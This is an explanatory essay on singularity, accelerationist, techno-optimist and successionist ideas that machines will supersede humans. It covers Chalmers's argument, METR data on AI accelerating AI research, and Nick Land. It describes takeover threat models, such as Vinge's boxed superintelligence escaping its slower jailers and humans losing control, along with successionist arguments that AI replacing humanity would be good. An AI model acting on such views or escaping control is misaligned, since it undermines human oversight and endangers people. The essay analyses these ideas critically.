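# Accelerationism, techno-optimism and the singularity: the idea that machines will supersede humans, and who believes it

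## What it means to say that machines will supersede humans

Supersession means that machines, or beings whose minds run on machines, replace humans as the most capable and powerful beings. Writers have speculated about it since the nineteenth century, and several present-day movements expect it, welcome it or hold related views. Believers in a technological singularity expect machines to improve machines until technical progress is too fast for humans to control or predict. Accelerationists want to speed up capitalism, technology or both. Techno-optimists believe that technology does, or could do, far more good than harm. Successionists think it would be good, or at least acceptable, for artificial intelligence (AI) to replace or rule humanity.

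One person can hold all of these views, but they answer different questions, and an objection that refutes one can have no bearing on another. Evidence that machines will not outthink people any time soon counts heavily against the singularity, but hardly at all against the view that a world of machine minds would be good, whenever it came. So it helps to separate the outcome a person has in mind from what the person claims about it.

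The idea that machines will supersede humans is older than the computer. In June 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler, then farming sheep in New Zealand, published *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to the Christchurch newspaper *The Press* under the name Cellarius. Butler treated machines as a new kingdom of life, descended from the lever and developing far faster than animals, and predicted that "in the course of ages we shall find ourselves the inferior race". He later used the idea in his novel *Erewhon*, as *The Press* recalled in 1935. The British crystallographer J. D. Bernal, in *The World, the Flesh & the Devil* (1929), expected people to become machines themselves through surgery, and called normal man "an evolutionary dead end". The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word "transhumanism". The historian Ingrid Dunér (2025), in *Julian Huxley, Evolutionism and the History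 of Transhumanism*, traces his use of it to a private note of 11 February 1951, inspired by the word "transhuman" in a T. S. Eliot play; the French engineer Jean Coutrot (1937) and the Canadian author W. D. Lighthall (1940) had each used "transhumanism" before him. Most readers first met the word in Huxley's 1957 essay *Transhumanism*, which does not discuss thinking machines. Huxley wanted "man remaining man, but transcending himself", through education, spiritual training, more beautiful towns and a population policy.

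### Three forms of supersession

Butler and Bernal imagined quite different outcomes. In Bernal's, supersession is a transformation, in which humans become something else. The routes to it include biological enhancement, merger with machines and mind uploading, which means copying the workings of a brain into a computer in the hope that the person carries on there.

In Bernal's account, a person first spends sixty to a hundred and twenty years in an ordinary body, occupied with dancing, poetry and love-making. Surgeons then move the brain into a rigid cylinder, keep it alive with an artificial heart, lungs and gut, and wire its nerves to instruments and mechanical limbs. Later, brains link up by radio into compound minds, which outlive their members because new brains join as old ones die. Synthetic parts eventually replace the brain cells, which Bernal thought would happen without any break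 in consciousness. The result is a posthuman, a being that humans made or that descends from them but is too different from them to count as human.

Transhumanism now means the movement to use technology to enhance humans beyond their current biological limits. In Huxley's version, man would remain man, but today's transhumanists, as Dunér describes them, want intelligent life to evolve past its human form. They also disagree a good deal among themselves. Thomas's *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations*, a hostile account, calls the movement "a broad church, a loose ideology" and finds both libertarians and social democrats in it.

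In a handover, humans live on but machines govern. Butler imagined that people would be to machines what horses and dogs are to people, and would probably be better off for it. He thought machines would treat people kindly because they would need humans to build, feed and repair them. That reason holds only while machines depend on humans, and Butler allowed that they might one day reproduce without help.

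*Alignment and succession the ideology of successionism*, a critical essay from the blog No Set Gauge, uses the term "control successionism" for the view that human judgement should not steer the future. In the mild version, which the essay describes as entirely reasonable, AI systems that nobody can bribe take over some of the work of government. In the extreme version, AI systems acting on their own volition decide how societies and even individual lives should go.

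Replacement is the form in which humans die out and machines remain. The same essay's term for the approving view is "experiential successionism": a universe with no humans or other organic life in it, only AIs, could still have moral worth, and could be better than a human future. (The word "replacement" also has a much milder use, for AI taking over the tasks that people do at work. Nobody dies out in that case.)

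The forms can occur together. Bernal thought that scientists and those who thought like them, perhaps a tenth of the world's population, might transform themselves while everybody else stayed as they were. The altered minority might then replace the rest, reducing their numbers in self-defence. Or, in something close to a handover, it might leave for space and keep the Earth as "a human zoo", so well run that the inhabitants would not know they were in one.

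Most current discussion starts from AI instead of surgery and uses two more terms, superintelligence and alignment. A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human performance in almost every field, though proposed thresholds vary. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, sets the threshold far above the human level, while *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (2026), by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, notes that some people expect machines to surpass the combined intelligence of humanity. Alignment is the task of making an AI system pursue the aims that its makers or users intend.

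If alignment works, a superintelligence could outdo every human at nearly everything and still take orders. Amadori and colleagues, who work at ControlAI and Conjecture in London, sort expert opinion partly by whether people expect humans to keep this control. Adherents of what they call the dominance doctrine expect whoever first builds a superintelligence to control it and to gain an overwhelming military and economic lead over everyone else. That would drastically change which humans rule, but machines would not have superseded humans. Adherents of the extinction doctrine expect control to fail. According to the paper, both camps agree that nobody could restrain an unaligned superintelligence, because it would out-plan any human attempt, but they disagree about whether researchers will solve alignment in time. Humans could also lose control without a fight. If organisations pass more and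 more decisions to AI systems because their competitors do, switching the systems off may eventually become too damaging to consider.

### Four claims that people run together

About any of these outcomes, a person can assert at least four things:

- Machines will supersede humans. This is a forecast, and evidence about technology bears on it.
- It would be good if they did. This is a value judgement, and no measurement of computing power can settle it.
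- People should hurry it along. This is a prescription.
- Nothing can stop it. This is a claim of inevitability: if such machines are possible at all, no law, treaty or change of heart will prevent somebody from building them, or prevent them from taking over.

Butler's letter predicts that machines will supersede humans, but its prescription is the opposite of the usual one. He wrote that machine supremacy was "simply a question of time", then immediately called for "war to the death" against every machine of every sort. It is hard to say how serious he was, but it is consistent to predict machine supremacy and oppose it. He anticipated the objection that people could no longer do without machines, and replied that, if so, their servitude had already begun.

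The claim that machines will inevitably supersede humans weakens every argument about what people should do, including the argument that they should speed it up. If nothing can stop the machines, speeding up their development can change only when they supersede humans, or perhaps which country builds them. Someone who argues both that supersession is certain and that people must speed it up needs to explain why an earlier date or a particular builder is worth the effort.

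People can forecast that machines will supersede humans without thinking it inevitable. Bernal gave his scheme "about an even chance". He was also unusually careful to separate forecasts from value judgements, and opened his book by distinguishing "the future of desire and the future of fate", which he thought human reason had never learnt to keep apart. He considered desire the worst guide to prediction, especially about the near future, where people still feel for those involved. But he added that human desires were themselves becoming the chief agent of change in the universe, a point that applies with some force to AI. If enough people with money and technical skill come to want machine successors, such successors become more likely, so the value judgement can affect whether the forecast comes true even though the two are logically separate.

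A person might also hold the value judgement alone, thinking that conscious machines would be excellent successors to humans but that nobody will ever build one. Even if succession would be good, the case for hurrying it requires further premises. At the least, haste must not spoil the result, and what people alive now stand to lose must not outweigh the gain from getting there sooner.

Many people want AI to advance quickly but don't want it to supersede humans. Some adherents of the dominance doctrine, for example, urge the United States and its allies to stay ahead in AI because they fear what China would do with the lead.

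Inevitability is a claim about what people can prevent, so even it can be separated from the prediction that machines will supersede humans. A sceptic can hold that no government could suppress such a technology and also doubt that the technology is possible. The separation is harder to see here than with the other claims, because anything that cannot be stopped will presumably happen.

### Where the four positions stand

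In the table, "core" marks a claim that a person must hold to count as an adherent, and "some" marks a claim that only some adherents hold.

| Position | It will happen | It would be good | Hurry it | Nothing can stop it | Forms in view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singularity | Core | Some | Some | Some | Any of the three |
| Accelerationism | Some | Some | Core, but for technology or capitalism in general | Some | None required; some adherents accept replacement |
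| Techno-optimism | Some | Core, but for technology in general | Some | Some | None required; some adherents hope for transformation |
| Successionism | Some | Core | Some | Some | Handover or replacement |

Accelerationists want to speed up technology or capitalism, and techno-optimists approve of technology, but neither group needs an opinion on whether machines will one day rule. Believers in the singularity forecast that machine intelligence will pass human intelligence, usually through an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which each version of an AI system helps to design a better one. They disagree about who will hold power afterwards. Of these views, only successionism, a term that the No Set Gauge essay credits to the AI researcher Andrew Critch, centres on a judgement about supersession itself.

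Four invented people show how the table works in practice.

An engineer who expects AI to wipe out humanity, and dreads it, makes the forecast but none of the other claims. If she expects the end to come through runaway self-improvement, she belongs only in the singularity row. There are many real people like her. Amadori and colleagues list estimates of the chance that humanity dies out after losing control of superintelligence. The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Paul Christiano both appear at 50%, so neither thinks the outcome inevitable. Yoshua Bengio, another leading researcher, signed a 2023 statement that put the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. That year he also signed an open letter asking for a six-month halt to AI experiments, the opposite of a call to hurry.

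An investor wants AI development to go as fast as possible because he thinks it will make people richer. He is an accelerationist and a techno-optimist. He expects AI to take over a lot of work while humans still own the capital and buy the products, so he does not forecast supersession, and he would be appalled to be called a successionist. But if the engineer is right about where the technology leads, the investor's money speeds up supersession, which neither of them wants. The table sorts people by their beliefs, which can be a poor guide to the effects of their actions.

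The third is a man who hopes to upload his mind. He values transformation, at least for himself, which makes him a transhumanist, but that alone does not put him in any row of the table. He may think his chances are slim, and he may well want AI development to slow down, since a hostile superintelligence could kill him before uploading is possible. His case also shows how much the border between transformation and replacement depends on philosophy. If consciousness requires living tissue, a man who gives up his brain for a copy dies and is replaced by a machine without experiences. If consciousness depends only on how a system is organised, the upload may be conscious, but it could be either him or somebody new who has his memories.

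The last of the four is a philosopher who would let humanity end if better minds followed. She is the only successionist among them, and her position is just a conditional value judgement. She need not expect such minds to arrive, and she has no reason to think them inevitable. She also has a fairly strong reason not to rush, because careless builders might produce successors that are cruel or feel nothing at all, and humanity would then have ended for no gain. She might well agree with the engineer about how fast to build AI this year.

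## The singularity: the argument that machine progress will run away from us

People who forecast that machines will supersede humans mostly rely on the feedback argument for an intelligence explosion. Writers use "the singularity" to mean this explosion or either of two other ideas, and evidence for one of the three often doesn't support the others.

### Three ideas under one name

The feedback argument comes from a 1965 paper by the British statistician I. J. Good. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass "all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. He thought it more likely than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine by the end of the twentieth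 century.

Good's best-known remark is that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make. Chalmers ends the quotation there, but in the same sentence Good added the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", which the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) includes in *Technological Singularity*. So Good's intelligence explosion could end with humans still in charge. Vinge thought this far too optimistic, arguing that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees.

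Vinge's own idea is mainly about the limits of prediction. He noticed that writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to work out in detail what technology might do, had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future". He argued that once minds greater than ours are driving events, neither novelists nor forecasters can work out what those minds will think or do. Vinge said he would be surprised if such minds appeared before 2005 or after 2030. Besides AI, he described three other ways they could arise: large computer networks might "wake up" together with their users, people might become superhuman through very close links with computers, or biologists might improve the human brain.

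Vinge also claimed that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will". He argued that every advance in automation brings such an economic, military or even artistic advantage that a government which forbids it only ensures that somebody else gets it first. This explains well why governments would be tempted to continue, but Vinge did not consider whether rivals could agree to stop and check on each other. The abstract of his essay, in the version titled *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), is blunter than the text: "Shortly after, the human era will be ended."

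The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the word famous with *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). His central idea is a "law of accelerating returns". He argues that information technology improves exponentially because people use each generation of tools to build the next, and that when one method reaches its limits, as vacuum tubes did, another such as transistors replaces it and the exponential improvement continues. He traces the same pattern back through human technology to biological evolution, so in his account the acceleration doesn't need a superhuman machine to start it. He predicted human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity in 2045, and kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). He forecasts what this report calls transformation, in which humans merge with machines rather than a separate race of machines taking over. He expects tiny robots in the bloodstream to connect human brains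 to computers in the cloud during the 2030s, and the merged minds to be about a million times more intelligent by 2045 than people are now.

These ideas fit together less well than the shared name suggests, as the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out in 2007. If Vinge is right that nobody can see past the arrival of superhuman minds, Kurzweil cannot justify drawing a smooth curve through it. If Good is right, progress should depart from that curve. Falling computing prices are decent evidence for Kurzweil's law, but they are little evidence of whether machines can improve their own designs. Chalmers distrusted extrapolation from hardware because he thought the main obstacle to AI was software.

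Among the early predictions, Good's deadline has passed, and so has 2021, the year Yudkowsky gave in 1996 and later disowned. Vinge's window has four years left. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), call it a scandal that a science-fiction dream of the 1990s still shapes debate about AI. They may be right about its influence, but the idea's origin doesn't affect whether machines can improve machines.

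### Chalmers's argument, premise by premise

The most careful statement of Good's idea is Chalmers's paper of 2010. He used "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then has three premises:

1. Before long, there will be AI.
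2. If there is AI, there will soon be AI+.
3. If there is AI+, there will soon be AI++.

It follows that there will be AI++ before too long. Chalmers allows generous timescales, with "before long" meaning within centuries and "soon" meaning within decades. Each premise also assumes there are no "defeaters", meaning anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest.

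Chalmers gave two arguments for the premise that there will be AI. The first is that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should manage it faster. Some philosophers reply that a simulated brain would lack understanding or consciousness. Chalmers avoided this objection by measuring intelligence only by what a system does, so his conclusion covers machines that may feel nothing.

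The objection that intelligence may not be a single quantity is harder to avoid. "Human-level" and "more intelligent than the most intelligent human" make sense only if humans and machines can be placed on one scale. If intelligence is many separate abilities, a machine can be far better than people at some and far worse at others, and there may never be a particular day on which AI arrives.

Chalmers repaired the argument by dropping intelligence from it. Suppose there is some ability G, perhaps programming, such that systems with more of it can build systems with proportionately more still. Suppose also that humans can build something better at G than they are. Then G will explode. Any other ability H will rise with it, provided that a large enough increase in G always brings some increase in H. I think this works as logic, but it replaces one big question with many smaller ones about which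 abilities rise with G. Chalmers found the link more plausible for the ability to do science than to be happy.

The step from AI to AI+ depends on how people build the first AI. Chalmers called a method extendible if its users can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction is not extendible. Brain emulation on its own isn't either, because a more faithful copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning probably is, because improving the learning algorithm or running it for longer produces a better system.

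This objection concerns hardware and experiments. A method can be extendible in theory while each extension requires more chips, electricity and months of testing than the last. Chalmers acknowledged the problem, noting that most feedback loops in nature stall for lack of resources such as energy, though he thought foreseeable energy supplies would last for many generations of AI+. But he classed shortages as defeaters, which places the objection under the argument's proviso rather than its premises. All three premises could therefore be true even if a shortage of chips prevented AI++ for good.

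The argument depends most on the step from AI+ to AI++. That step requires what Chalmers called a proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. The thesis would fail if returns diminished. In his example, a 10% gain in one generation allows only a 5% gain in the next, then 2.5%, and so on. Machines would keep improving forever, but their total improvement would never exceed about 21%.

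Chalmers thought increasing returns to intelligence more likely than diminishing ones, because slightly better designers make breakthroughs. He pointed out that the gap between Alan Turing and an average human is small on any scale that includes mice, yet it was the difference between inventing the computer and inventing nothing of importance. But Turing worked at the beginning of a new field, so his example does little to answer people who expect diminishing returns later, after the easy discoveries are gone. As a fallback, Chalmers argued that a modest gain in intelligence combined with a huge gain in speed would produce some of the same effects.

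Despite the attention he gave these obstacles, he thought a singularity was most likely to be prevented by a lack of motivation. People might decide not to build AI+, or AI+ systems might decide not to build their successors. But when he raised the subject at the West Point military academy, the consensus among cadets and staff was that the United States would not try to prevent such research, for fear that a foreign power would succeed first.

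### The dispute is over one exponent

A simple growth model shows how much depends on the returns to intelligence. Let I be the ability of AI systems at improving AI, with I = 1 at the start, and suppose that

dI/dt = k·I^p

The left side is the rate of improvement. The constant k sets the pace, and p sets how strongly current ability affects further progress. Doubling I multiplies the rate of improvement by 2^p. With k = 0.5 per year, the solutions are I = (1 + t/4)² for p = 0.5, I = e^(t/2) for p = 1, and I = 1/(1 − t/4)² for p = 1.5.

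| | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 year | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.78 |
| After 2 years | 2.25 | 2.7 | 4 |
| After 3 years | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| After 4 years | 4 | 7.4 | infinite |
| Time to reach I = 100 | 36 years | 9.2 years | 3.6 years |

When p = 1, every doubling takes the same time, which is ordinary exponential growth. Each doubling takes longer than the one before if p is below 1, and less time if p is above 1. With p = 1.5, the first doubling takes about 1.17 years, the next 0.83 and the next 0.59. These periods add up to four years, so infinitely many doublings fit within four years. Yudkowsky's 1996 version of the singularity followed the same pattern, with computing speed doubling after two years, then one year, then six months, then three months.

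No real quantity becomes infinite. Long before year four, a real system would run short of chips, power, data or time for experiments, and the laws of physics would stop it eventually. In practice, p > 1 means that improvement keeps accelerating until some limit outside the formula takes over. Where that limit lies then matters a great deal, since it could be slightly above the best human or a million times higher. Chalmers saw little reason to think that human brains are near the top of what physics allows. Also, p could start above 1 and fall as the easy improvements run out.

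Even so, believers and sceptics about an intelligence explosion mostly disagree about p. Someone who thinks that good ideas get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them is saying that p is below 1. Good's word "explosion" suggests a value above 1, but Chalmers's claim can hold with a lower one. He suggested that AI++ might mean a hundred times human intelligence, and if the model starts at the human level, it gets there in 36 years even with p = 0.5, which is more or less "within decades". *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports that AI experts polled in 2012 and 2013 also leaned towards a slow version, giving a median 10% chance of superintelligence within two years of human-level AI and 75% within thirty.

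The value of p is very hard to measure for two reasons. First, the curves start out close together. After a year the totals are 1.56, 1.65 and 1.78, and nobody can measure AI ability that precisely. With p = 1.1, the curve becomes infinite only in year 20, and for the first few years it looks much like an ordinary exponential. Second, p depends on the unit. If we plot the logarithm of I instead of I, exponential growth becomes a straight line. Chalmers conceded that almost any measure on which intelligence explodes can be rescaled so that it doesn't. He therefore asked for a measure that fits people's ordinary sense of what "more intelligent" means, but nobody has a good one.

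### How much AI now speeds up AI research

For decades people argued about p without any data. They now have some, mostly from the past year, because AI systems do a good deal of AI research.

The best-known measure comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR pays people to do a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and times them. They are skilled professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A model's time horizon is how long people take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In November 2026, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up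 to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

The growth model gives a steady doubling time when p = 1, but the exponent can't be read straight off METR's chart. AI companies were also buying more chips and hiring more researchers throughout the period, so the chart mixes feedback with outside investment. Hours of human work are also an uneven scale of difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician William Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold jumps.

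METR's estimate of how fast time horizons are growing is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), a pseudonymous analyst, redid the calculation in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, including tasks that no human had finished. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. The analyst could not test whether METR had given its harder tasks to more skilled people, which might also change the doubling time.

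Performance on real work looks much worse. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared horizons inferred from benchmark scores with internal data from OpenAI and Google on what their AI systems do for staff. For tasks that the AI completes 80% of the time, the benchmark-based estimates were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. At OpenAI the gap widened between June and October 2026. If Naam is right, forecasters are using the wrong curve when they extend METR's to research lasting months or years.

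Models are also better at some kinds of work than others. METR's November tests included tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that models were asked to design new AI evaluations and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. The likely reason is that developers train models by rewarding correct answers, which is easy in coding and mathematics but hard where nobody can quickly say what a correct answer is, as when a researcher chooses what to work on next. This is an example of the worry about separate abilities. Programming may be the G that explodes, but if research judgement doesn't improve with it, people will still have to supply that judgement, and their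 speed will limit progress.

Time horizons are only indirect evidence about feedback, but AI companies have more direct figures. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and it measures the share of work Claude led, which may differ from its share of progress. Still, measurement error alone would probably not explain such a large rise in six months.

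METR then spent several months inside the company. Its report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is weaker because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), METR concluded that AI capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own work probably accounts for most of the acceleration. METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

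What does a doubling imply about the feedback? Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, tried to reason backwards from it:

- Overall capability depends on both the amount of computing used in training and the efficiency of the algorithms. If only the algorithms sped up, they must be improving two to three times as fast as before.
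- Better algorithms come from researchers' labour and from experiments, which need computing power. If the two matter about equally, labour must have sped up by the square of that figure, so four to nine times.
- Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the current speed-up has to be larger again, perhaps tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally put the speedup at about twelvefold, which fits, though people are not very good at judging how much their tools help them. Cotra concludes that if the acceleration compounds, simple extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. But her arithmetic also suggests strong bottlenecks, since on her assumptions the company makes only twice the progress when its researchers work ten times faster.

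The researcher Tom Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, is more cautious and comes closest to addressing p directly. He asks whether the loop would speed up over time if the supply of computing stayed fixed, and splits the loop into three stages. First, better AI must supply more research labour, and he found METR's evidence for this much stronger than he had expected. Second, more labour must increase total research effort, and he changed his mind only slightly about this. A doubled pace rules out the view that a shortage of computing would block any large speed-up, but the shortage could easily limit progress later. Third, more effort must produce better AI, which seems to have become a little easier than he had thought. Davidson now expects AI to automate AI research sooner than he did, but he considers an explosion after that "far from inevitable".

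That seems about right. The feedback Good described exists, which a sceptic could reasonably have doubted a few years ago. But the doubled pace was measured while the companies' stock of chips was also growing, so p could be above or below 1.

### Whether institutions would slow it down

Even if the exponent turns out to be high, machines would not necessarily take over the world outside the laboratory quickly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that human and organisational change, more than AI capability, will set the pace at which society is transformed. They still expect capabilities to improve quickly, call the technology transformative and take self-improving AI seriously enough to start a research organisation that will, among other things, measure it. Two of them had set out the underlying view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's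 *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which compares AI with electricity and the internet and rejects the idea that it is a separate species.

Kapoor and colleagues give the example of medicine. AI may well speed up the discovery of drugs, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks, however promising the drug. They want reformers to ask how testing could become faster, for instance through more use of computer simulation. But they reject the assumption that a superintelligence would remove such obstacles by itself. They find this assumption both among AI executives who promise a century of progress in a few years and among some of the industry's fiercest critics.

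Part of their case does concern the feedback loop. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones, which fits METR's results on judgement. They had AI agents carry out open-ended AI research and write papers on it, and expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers. They call these first results and plan to repeat the test as models improve.

The argument from institutions is strong for hospitals, courts and schools, but weakest inside an AI company, where the people who build a new tool can adopt it the same afternoon and no regulator has to approve an experiment. Slow institutions could therefore hold back AI's effects on society for years without doing much to slow AI's improvement of AI, widening the gap between what machines can do and what people let them do. Whether the gap could last depends on how far a superintelligence would need anyone's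 permission, which Kapoor and colleagues and their opponents disagree about.

### What a runaway would leave open

None of Chalmers's premises is about value, so even if his argument for AI++ is sound, it does not show that AI++ would be good, as he explicitly acknowledged. He wrote that replacing humans entirely would plausibly be bad from our own point of view, but that one could argue it would be good from a neutral one if the value of a life depends on its intelligence and complexity. He left the question open, though the roboticist Hans Moravec had already welcomed machine successors.

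One might hope that very intelligent machines would also be morally good. Chalmers traced this hope to Immanuel Kant, who held that a fully rational being would be fully moral. If Kant was right, and if intelligence brings rationality with it, an intelligence explosion would also be "a morality explosion". David Hume held that reason alone does not determine what anyone wants, so a machine could want anything, however intelligent it was. Chalmers leaned towards Hume but was not sure.

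The argument also does not establish which form supersession would take. Chalmers listed four possible fates for humans in a world with AI++: extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration. Extinction is replacement. Inferiority, in which humans live on among more powerful machines, is roughly a handover. Integration, in which people become superintelligent themselves, is transformation. Isolation, in which humans and machines have almost nothing to do with each other, does not fit neatly into any of the three forms.

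The outcome depends partly on which inventions come first. If people reach AI+ by emulating or enhancing human brains, the resulting minds will probably start out with human values, so Chalmers thought this path safer. If they reach it through machine learning, somebody has to get the values right. Good's hope for a docile machine then becomes critical, and neither Vinge nor Chalmers thought that people could keep a superintelligence locked up while they checked it. Vinge imagined a prisoner whose jailers think a million times more slowly than he does, and thought that the prisoner would find a way out over years of his own time.

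Chalmers preferred integration, but he thought that anyone who wanted to keep up with the machines would eventually have to give up the biological brain. Vinge had doubts about even the most benign outcome, in which humans become their own successors and live as long as they like. He thought that a mind that never grew would, after a few thousand years, be more like a repeating tape loop than a person. It would therefore have to grow, and he wondered what fellow-feeling such a vast mind could have for the person it had once been.

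## Accelerationism: from Nick Land to effective accelerationism

Good's feedback loop could run inside a single laboratory. Accelerationists look at a much larger loop, in which profits pay for new technology and new technology brings in more profits. They all want some part of that loop to run faster, but they disagree about whether people can steer it and what happens to people if they can't.

### Deleuze and Guattari: capitalism as a solvent

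The idea goes back to *Anti-Oedipus* (1972), by the French philosopher Gilles Deleuze and the psychoanalyst Félix Guattari. In their account, older societies attach human desires to fixed forms, so that custom settles whom people marry, what they eat and whose land they work. Capitalism detaches desires from these forms, because anything with a price can go to whoever will pay. Deleuze and Guattari called this loosening "deterritorialization" and thought capitalism did more of it than any earlier system. But the loosening is never complete, because capitalism has to turn each loosened desire into something to sell, so it keeps tying people to new fixed forms and reviving old ones.

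This raised the question of what the left should do. The economist Samir Amin advised poor countries to withdraw from the world market. Deleuze and Guattari wondered whether the revolutionary path might instead lead further into the market, and borrowed Nietzsche's phrase "accelerate the process". Karl Marx had argued similarly in 1848, when he supported free trade because it was destructive and would hasten the revolution. Deleuze and Guattari wanted to speed up the loosening itself, past the point where capitalism could contain it. They described desire as an impersonal flow that no human self owns, which made it easier for a later reader to leave humans out, though they weren't forecasting a takeover by machines.

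### Land: capital as an inhuman intelligence

That reader was Nick Land, an English philosopher born in 1962 who taught at the University of Warwick. In 1995 he and the cyberfeminist Sadie Plant founded the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit there, a group of students, theorists and artists who mixed French philosophy with cyberpunk fiction and rave music, and who took a lot of amphetamine. Land kept the idea of deterritorialization but, according to Compact's *The Dialectic of Dark Enlightenment*, denied that any form of it exists beyond capitalism. In his view, capitalism absorbs every attempt to steer the process elsewhere, especially by the left. Blaze Media quotes a line in which, by 2017, he saw no difference between destroying capitalism and intensifying it.

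Land's writing from the 1990s is closer to science fiction than to ordinary philosophy, so any orderly version of his argument is a reconstruction. It goes roughly like this:

1. Commerce and technology amplify each other, since profits buy better machines and better machines raise profits.
2. Competition decides what survives. A firm that replaces slow human judgement with something faster beats one that doesn't, whatever the people in either firm would prefer.
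3. A process that tries things, keeps what works and reinvests the gains is a kind of intelligence, even though nobody designed it and it has no human aims.
4. Humans are only its present components. Once markets can produce intelligence directly, the process no longer needs them.

On this view, the usual actors in economic history, such as merchants, empires and parliaments, are what Epoch Magazine calls "surface effects" of the loop. In "Meltdown", a talk he gave at a Warwick conference in 1994, Land described the last step, in which a "technocapital singularity" captures the Earth. The talk's most famous line is "Nothing human makes it out of the near future". A year earlier he had called capitalism "an invasion from the future" by an artificial intelligence that builds itself from "enemy resources", meaning mankind, according to *Silicon Valley's Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* (*The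 New Yorker*, 2026).

Land seems to mean something close to a literal invasion from the future, in which effects come before their causes. In her interview *In conversation with Nick Land, the 'father of accelerationism'* (2025), Monica Sobchak asked him about the Warwick group's old stories of entities that haunt human minds. He told her that the entities were not metaphors and were roughly AIs travelling back through time. The group also had a more modest idea that doesn't require time travel, "hyperstition", a fiction that makes itself real. For example, investors who believe that superintelligence is coming fund the laboratories that try to build it.

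The second step in the argument is the strongest. Competition can push human judgement out of finance even if nobody wants that to happen. Richard Craib, who flew Land to San Francisco for a party in early 2026, runs Numerai, a hedge fund where AI makes the trades. Its chief data officer was working hard to automate his own job.

The third step is weaker. A process can escape everyone's control without having aims of its own, as a traffic jam does. Capital also depends on customers, and while the customers are people, a company that ignores what they want tends to go bankrupt. Land's conclusion therefore requires machines to become owners and buyers as well as workers. That could happen, but it would take more than rising automation. A loop that amplifies itself also need not keep accelerating, because its speed, like that of an intelligence explosion, depends on returns that could diminish.

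Governments have also stopped profitable technologies. In 1987 they agreed to phase down the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and the industry changed its products. Land could answer that such agreements only delay the larger process, but unless he says what stopping it would look like, no evidence could count against his view.

### What Land wants from it

Land moved from the revolutionary left to the far right, but the Australian philosopher Vincent Lê (2026) argues in *The no-human future* that Land's motive stayed the same. On Lê's reading, Land has always wanted to attack human narcissism, the habit of supposing that the universe revolves around us. Around 1988, Land thought an insurrection against capitalism would do this best. By 1993 he had decided that capitalism's own technology would do it better, because a superintelligence would expose human intelligence as a limited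 accident. Lê also wrote a book on Land, *Unknown Lands* (2025), mostly in 2017 and 2018, according to Hurst (2026) in *Land Down Under*.

This explains Land's changes of side better than the idea that he lost his nerve or his mind, though he did have a breakdown in the late 1990s, leave academic life and resurface in Shanghai. It also explains why he isn't troubled by the objection that runaway technology could end humanity. Most people would see that as a harm, but on Lê's reading, Land sees it as closer to a proof, since death shows that none of our beliefs, values or ideals will survive.

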